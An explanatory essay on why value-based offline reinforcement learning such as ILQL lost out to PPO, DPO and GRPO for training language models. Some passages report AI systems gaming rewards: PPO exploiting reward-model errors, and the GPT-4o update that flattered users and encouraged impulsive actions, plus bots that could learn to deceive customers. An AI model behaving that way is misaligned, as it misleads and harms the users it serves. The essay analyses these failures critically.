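The simplest explanation is that most preference training has dealt with single replies. A person compares two complete answers to a prompt, and the episode ends. Value-based methods are especially good at learning how an early action makes a later success possible, which matters less when there is no later turn. This fits the tests by Sodhi and colleagues, in which ILQL had no consistent advantage in choosing a single service reply.

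The explanation is weaker for long answers. A model may write thousands of tokens to solve a mathematical problem, and an error near the start can spoil everything after it. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, including tokens that did not contribute to its success. Finer credit assignment should help here even though the task has only one turn.

Sergey Levine, a co-author of ILQL, argued soon after ChatGPT's release that training on preferences had produced a system that gave compelling answers but almost never asked clarifying questions. In *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, he distinguishes satisfying a user's preferences from pursuing a goal over a whole conversation. Estimates of long-term value are of little use to a company that rewards only the next reply, but this is a consequence of the goal the company chose.

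### Fresh samples are cheap

Offline learning is most useful when new experience is hard to collect. A language model needs only computation to generate new text. It can also restart from the same prompt any number of times, whereas a robot would need someone to put the objects back before each new attempt.

In 2019, a way to score the new text was missing. A reward model can rate any number of new replies without asking a person. If the phone seller's policy overrated "lamp", low scores could correct the mistake, but a fixed log could not.

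Comparisons of training methods support this explanation. In a study described in Yang and colleagues' survey, Lanchantin and others compared DPO and GRPO using training data that ranged from entirely fixed to continually refreshed. Fresh or partly fresh data gave consistently and substantially better results than entirely fixed data, both on tasks with checkable answers and on those without. Another study in the survey found that DPO on fixed data could still improve reasoning. Neither study tested ILQL, so they don't show how well Q-values work.

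A reward model, like a Q-function, is a learned estimate that can be wrong about unfamiliar text. PPO scores fresh samples with the reward model, but those scores may differ from a person's judgment. PPO can therefore train a model to exploit errors in its reward model, much as Q-learning exploits errors in its own targets. Developers can collect new human comparisons as the policy changes, which a fixed log does not allow.

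This problem largely disappears when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, apart from loopholes in the check. It is worst in sales, because a reward model can judge whether the seller's message sounds polite, but only a buyer can decide whether to pay. Simulated buyers can easily supply new conversations, but they have the same weaknesses that ArCHer's agents found in their simulated partners. The availability of fresh samples is therefore a very good explanation for how reasoning models are trained, but a much weaker one for sales agents.

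### Preference pairs fit DPO

DPO offered a second route for companies that already had pairs of replies. It trains one model with an ordinary classification loss and needs only a frozen copy of that model for comparison. A developer with a supervised training program could adopt it without building a reward model or generating text during training.

Production training did adopt one member of the value-learning family, DPO, which has no bootstrapping, separate critic or maximum over tokens. DPO's derivation treats changes in the model's probabilities as advantages, and Yang and colleagues call it the most prominent example of offline reinforcement learning for language models.

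Preference pairs are only one kind of available data. Most users never compare two replies, but many press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, stop replying or buy something. DRO, a squared-loss method, can use a single reply with a numerical score, which is closer to what a company's logs contain. DPO suited the available data partly because companies had created many preference pairs by paying people to compare replies.

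GRPO requires generating several answers for every prompt, but it can use an automatic check directly and needs no human comparisons. DPO's convenience therefore cannot explain the later move to GRPO either.

### Extra networks, during training and afterwards

Yang and colleagues note that PPO's critic, a value network, is usually a full-sized language model, which doubles the memory that training requires. Yet PPO was the standard method for several years, so the extra memory alone did not deter developers.

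They dropped it after finding that several samples could do the same job. Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematical problem, and only the first is correct. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Computing these advantages doesn't require a network to predict how hard the problem is. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

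Results from two earlier methods had already supported removing the critic. ReMax compares each sampled answer's reward with that of the answer the model produces by always picking the most likely token. It halved memory use and doubled training speed relative to PPO, with equal task performance. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other sampled answers. It consistently outperformed PPO in experiments by Ahmadian and others. Since the critic no longer improved results, the memory and computation it required became a good reason to remove it.

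ILQL also takes more computation to deploy than PPO, because its value network must run for every token a user receives, whereas PPO's critic is needed only during training. For a company with many users, running the value network could soon cost more than training. ShiQ and TBRM avoid this problem because they train the language model itself, and only that model has to run afterward. They appeared in 2025, when PPO, DPO and GRPO already had established software and years of practical use.

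ILQL's many settings are a smaller obstacle, since PPO is also hard to tune. AgileRL lists 24 parameters for its ILQL class, including the expectile, the discount factor and several limits on the values. PPO-max, one project in the survey, consisted largely of testing PPO's many implementation choices to find a stable combination.

Policy methods are more convenient for language models. A policy gradient adjusts a pretrained model's token probabilities directly, while Q-learning needs a new value output or a way to reinterpret those probabilities as values. Modern vocabularies of 32,000 to 150,000 tokens also leave Q-learning with many more untested value estimates than it had in the 2019 chatbots.

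### Do value errors grow with the length of the task?

A more fundamental objection is that Q-learning may not improve with scale as other training methods do. Seohong Park (2025) argues in *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that Q-learning struggles with problems that require more than about 100 meaningful decisions. In his view, biases in bootstrapped targets accumulate over a long task, and more data and larger networks do not easily remove them.

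Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, give a simple formula for this accumulation. Consider a fixed chain of $H$ decisions whose final value is known. Let $e_t$ be the amount by which the estimate at step $t$ misses its one-step target. The error in the first value is exactly

$$\epsilon_0 = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} e_t$$

Training reduces the average of $e_t^2$, written $L_{\text{TD}}$, but the sum of the errors can remain large. If the errors average to zero and are nearly independent, the typical error in the first value is $\sqrt{H L_{\text{TD}}}$ over $H$ token decisions. At a loss of 0.01, each estimate misses its target by about 0.1, but the first value is wrong by about 1.3 over 180 token decisions and by 10 over 10,000.

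If every individual error has the same sign, the accumulated errors are 18 and 1,000. This case is closer to Park's concern because taking a maximum over noisy values pushes estimates in one direction. A discount factor of 0.99 limits the accumulation to a horizon of about 100 steps, but it also limits how far ahead the system can plan.

Park's post draws on experiments in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), in which simulated agents had to manipulate cubes, solve puzzles and steer a humanoid through mazes. The datasets grew to a billion examples, about 1,000 times the usual size, and the researchers made sure they contained enough information to solve the tasks. None of the four standard offline methods tested solved every task, and performance often stopped improving far below the best possible level. One of the four was IQL, on which ILQL is based.

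The failures alone do not establish that bootstrapping was to blame, because one of the four methods only imitated the data and another learned from complete outcomes without one-step targets. The better evidence is that shortening the chain of decisions helped across the tasks, while larger models and longer training did not.

One way to shorten the chain is to follow the log for $n$ steps before using a value estimate. Xu and colleagues show why this is not a general cure. The squared error in the first value is approximately

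$$\frac{H}{n} L_{\text{TD}}^{(n)} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 H^2 \bar A_\mu^2$$

Here $\bar A_\mu$ is how much worse the logged actions are, on average, than those of the policy being evaluated. With 180 steps and the same loss of 0.01, following the log for ten steps reduces the error from 1.3 to about 0.45 if the logged actions are each worse by 0.001, but raises it to about 1.7 if they are each worse by 0.01. The method therefore helps only when the logged speakers were nearly as good as the new policy.

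At each step, their remedy continues along the log only if the critic values the logged action at least as highly as the best of several actions sampled from an imitation model. Otherwise it stops and uses the usual one-step target. This beat both one-step learning and learning with a fixed number of steps on long control tasks, although most of the targets still covered only one or a few steps. If the critic misjudges the logged action, the method can still cut the target in the wrong place.

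None of these experiments involved language. A token-level method makes 1,000 updates over a 1,000-token reply, which perhaps contains only a few dozen meaningful choices. Treating the whole reply as one action, as ArCHer's critic does, shortens the chain of updates considerably. The mixed results of bootstrapping in the dialogue tests are consistent with Park's argument, but those conversations were short and other explanations also fit the results.

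OpenAI chose PPO in 2022, three years before Park's post, so a 2025 scaling study cannot explain that choice, although experienced researchers may already have expected Q-learning to be unstable. Park also points out that large successes such as AlphaGo did not rely on one-step value learning. This partly reflects where researchers put their effort, and in Go and language they could generate experience easily.

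Park remains optimistic about reusing old data and calls for better algorithms. A later post, *RL without TD learning* (Park, 2025), presents an algorithm that divides a long task into parts instead of passing values back one step at a time.

### The case for logged conversations

Levine gives the best reason to keep working on the problem despite these difficulties. He imagines a technical support service with two kinds of expert. One puts annoyed customers in a good mood but often fails to fix the computer. The other can fix it but loses customers who have no patience for a long procedure. A system trained on logs of their conversations could learn to calm the customer and then fix the computer, although no logged conversation contains both.

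Suppose the friendly expert solves 10 per cent of problems after calming a customer, while the technical expert solves 80 per cent when the customer is already patient. A Monte Carlo critic would value the friendly opening at 0.1, because only 10 per cent of those conversations ended in a solution. A filter would discard most of those conversations. A bootstrapped critic could raise the value towards 0.8 if it represented the calmed customer and the already patient one as being in the same state.

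Levine expects models to learn that recognition during pretraining, since people's moods help predict what they will write. Existing results only partly support this. ILQL joined routes well in the mazes, where the shared positions were explicit, but did not beat the simpler Monte Carlo method in the dialogues of *LMRL Gym*. A larger model might recognise shared situations better, but no published test has used modern models to compare the two methods on a large log of real customer conversations.

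His argument is strongest for goals that preference labels measure badly. A student may prefer the tutor who gives away the answer, but an exam a week later would show which tutor taught more. People comparing two replies cannot see that result. A school with thousands of recorded lessons and their exam scores would have the data an offline method needs.

Levine notes that the methods had worked with tens of thousands of logged interactions, while some tasks might have only a handful of complete dialogues. The text of a dialogue also leaves out part of the situation, such as what the student already knows. And a company with an automated tutor could eventually test it on consenting students. The old lessons would then be a starting point rather than the only training data.

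Some researchers have continued in this direction. PNLC, a 2025 method, trains a small value model on logged data with an IQL-style loss. The value model helps a large language model evaluate and revise its plans during negotiation and tool use. The large model needs no further training, which partly addresses the cost objection, but the value model still has to run during the conversation.

### When users reward flattery

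The same data that make Levine's proposal attractive can teach a system to please people in ways that harm them. Levine acknowledges that a support bot might learn to make customers believe their problem is solved, and that sales or disinformation bots could learn to deceive. A system that predicts people's reactions well is better able to do this.

The best-known example of user feedback going wrong in a production chatbot is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

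The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said such votes are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But together with other changes, the new reward weakened the influence of the main reward signal. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

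According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the offline evaluations before release missed the model's flattery, though some testers felt the model seemed slightly off. Users in A/B tests, which compare two versions with different groups, liked the new version, and OpenAI released it. This weakness of the A/B tests was predictable, because users who reward flattery with a thumbs-up will probably also prefer a flattering model in a trial.

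Nothing indicates that Q-learning was involved, and OpenAI attributes the failure to the rewards it used, so the episode does not explain why companies avoided methods such as ILQL. Any algorithm that optimises approval can have this problem. Jaques and colleagues had found it on a much smaller scale, when the chatbot with the best user reactions in their comparison received poor ratings. The KL penalty did little to curb their chatbots' cheerful phrases because such phrases are ordinary language, and the same is true of flattery.

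OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer horizon helps only if the distant reward measures something good for the user, although the plan would seem to favour methods that estimate such rewards. If the reward measures how often people return, a chatbot could increase it by making them dependent. OpenAI raised emotional over-reliance as one of its concerns about the withdrawn model. A tutor rewarded for exam results has a safer goal than one rewarded for the student's mood, even if both plan equally far ahead.

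### Long tasks and credit for single tokens

Learned values should be more useful for agents that work for hours. A single score at the end gives little information about which of hundreds of actions mattered, and generating another complete attempt takes a lot of time and compute. Research from 2025 and 2026 has renewed interest in assigning credit more precisely, although much of it still avoids a separate critic.

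One reason is that GRPO may distinguish between tokens better than its formula suggests. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how each token's probability changed during training on mathematics. Nearly half the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their answer's advantage, so tokens in wrong answers often became more likely and tokens in right answers less likely.

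They explain this by the network parameters that tokens share. When two answers contain the same token in similar contexts, an update to one also changes the other, in proportion to $(1-\pi_1)(1-\pi_2)$, where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the token's probabilities in the two places. This factor is 0.49 if both probabilities are 0.3, but 0.0001 if both are 0.99, so the effect is largest for tokens the model is uncertain about.

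When a phrase appears in both right and wrong answers, the updates that raise and lower its probability largely cancel, so training mainly reinforces steps that appear mostly in right answers. To test this explanation, Cheng and colleagues estimated token values by generating many continuations and found that the tokens GRPO made more likely had higher values than those it made less likely. Keeping answers to the same problem in one update also improved training, as their explanation predicts. The effect depends on having several comparable answers, so it should be weaker for a long negotiation that happens only once.

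*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in an idealised model with continuous actions, the gradients of PPO and GRPO already carry information about how earlier states affect later reward. A real language model chooses discrete tokens, which interrupts part of that signal. The paper's bound on the missing part is small when the model is almost certain of its next token, which is less reassuring for credit assignment because the important choices are often the uncertain ones.

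Other methods calculate credit explicitly without training a value network. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of success after each token by comparing how likely a model finds that token with and without access to the correct final answer. If the token is three times as likely with the answer, the method multiplies the odds of success by three.

If the estimated chance of success is 50 per cent, that token raises it to 75 per cent, which gives an advantage of 0.25. If the estimate is already 95 per cent, the same evidence raises it only to about 98 per cent, an advantage of 0.03. Most credit therefore goes to tokens written while the outcome still seems uncertain.

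Across two models and seven reasoning benchmarks, OPPO improved on GRPO and two other methods by up to 6 percentage points, and its advantage grew with the length of the answers. This is good evidence that uniform credit hurts performance on long answers. But OPPO needs the correct answer during training, which a negotiation or tutoring session doesn't have.

Developers have also returned to critics for long chains of reasoning, but they had to fix two problems. PPO's usual advantage estimate gives distant rewards little direct weight. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away counts for about 0.6 per cent, so earlier tokens depend on the critic to pass the information back. Developers often start that critic from the reward model, which was trained to score complete answers and is biased on partial ones. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes VC-PPO, which addresses both problems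 by training the critic before the policy starts to change and by using different values of $\lambda$ for the policy and the critic. VAPO also adjusts $\lambda$ to the length of the answer. In both methods, a learned value function clearly improved results on long reasoning tasks.

For agents, whether a situation can be revisited matters as much as the length of the task. VinePPO estimates the value of a partial answer without a critic by restarting the language model from that point and generating several endings. This is possible for a proof or a piece of code, but not for a negotiation with a customer, because an insulting offer cannot be undone. GiGPO instead finds steps at which several attempts reached the same state and compares what the agent did next. This suits websites and phones, where screens recur, for much the same reason that bootstrapping suited Digi-Q.

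Some newer methods also reuse small amounts of old data. RLEP mixes successful attempts from earlier training into each new batch. ARPO, which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, adds a stored success when every new attempt at a task has failed, because the group would otherwise give GRPO no training signal. Both methods still collect new attempts, so the stored successes help the model past difficult points but make up only part of its training data.
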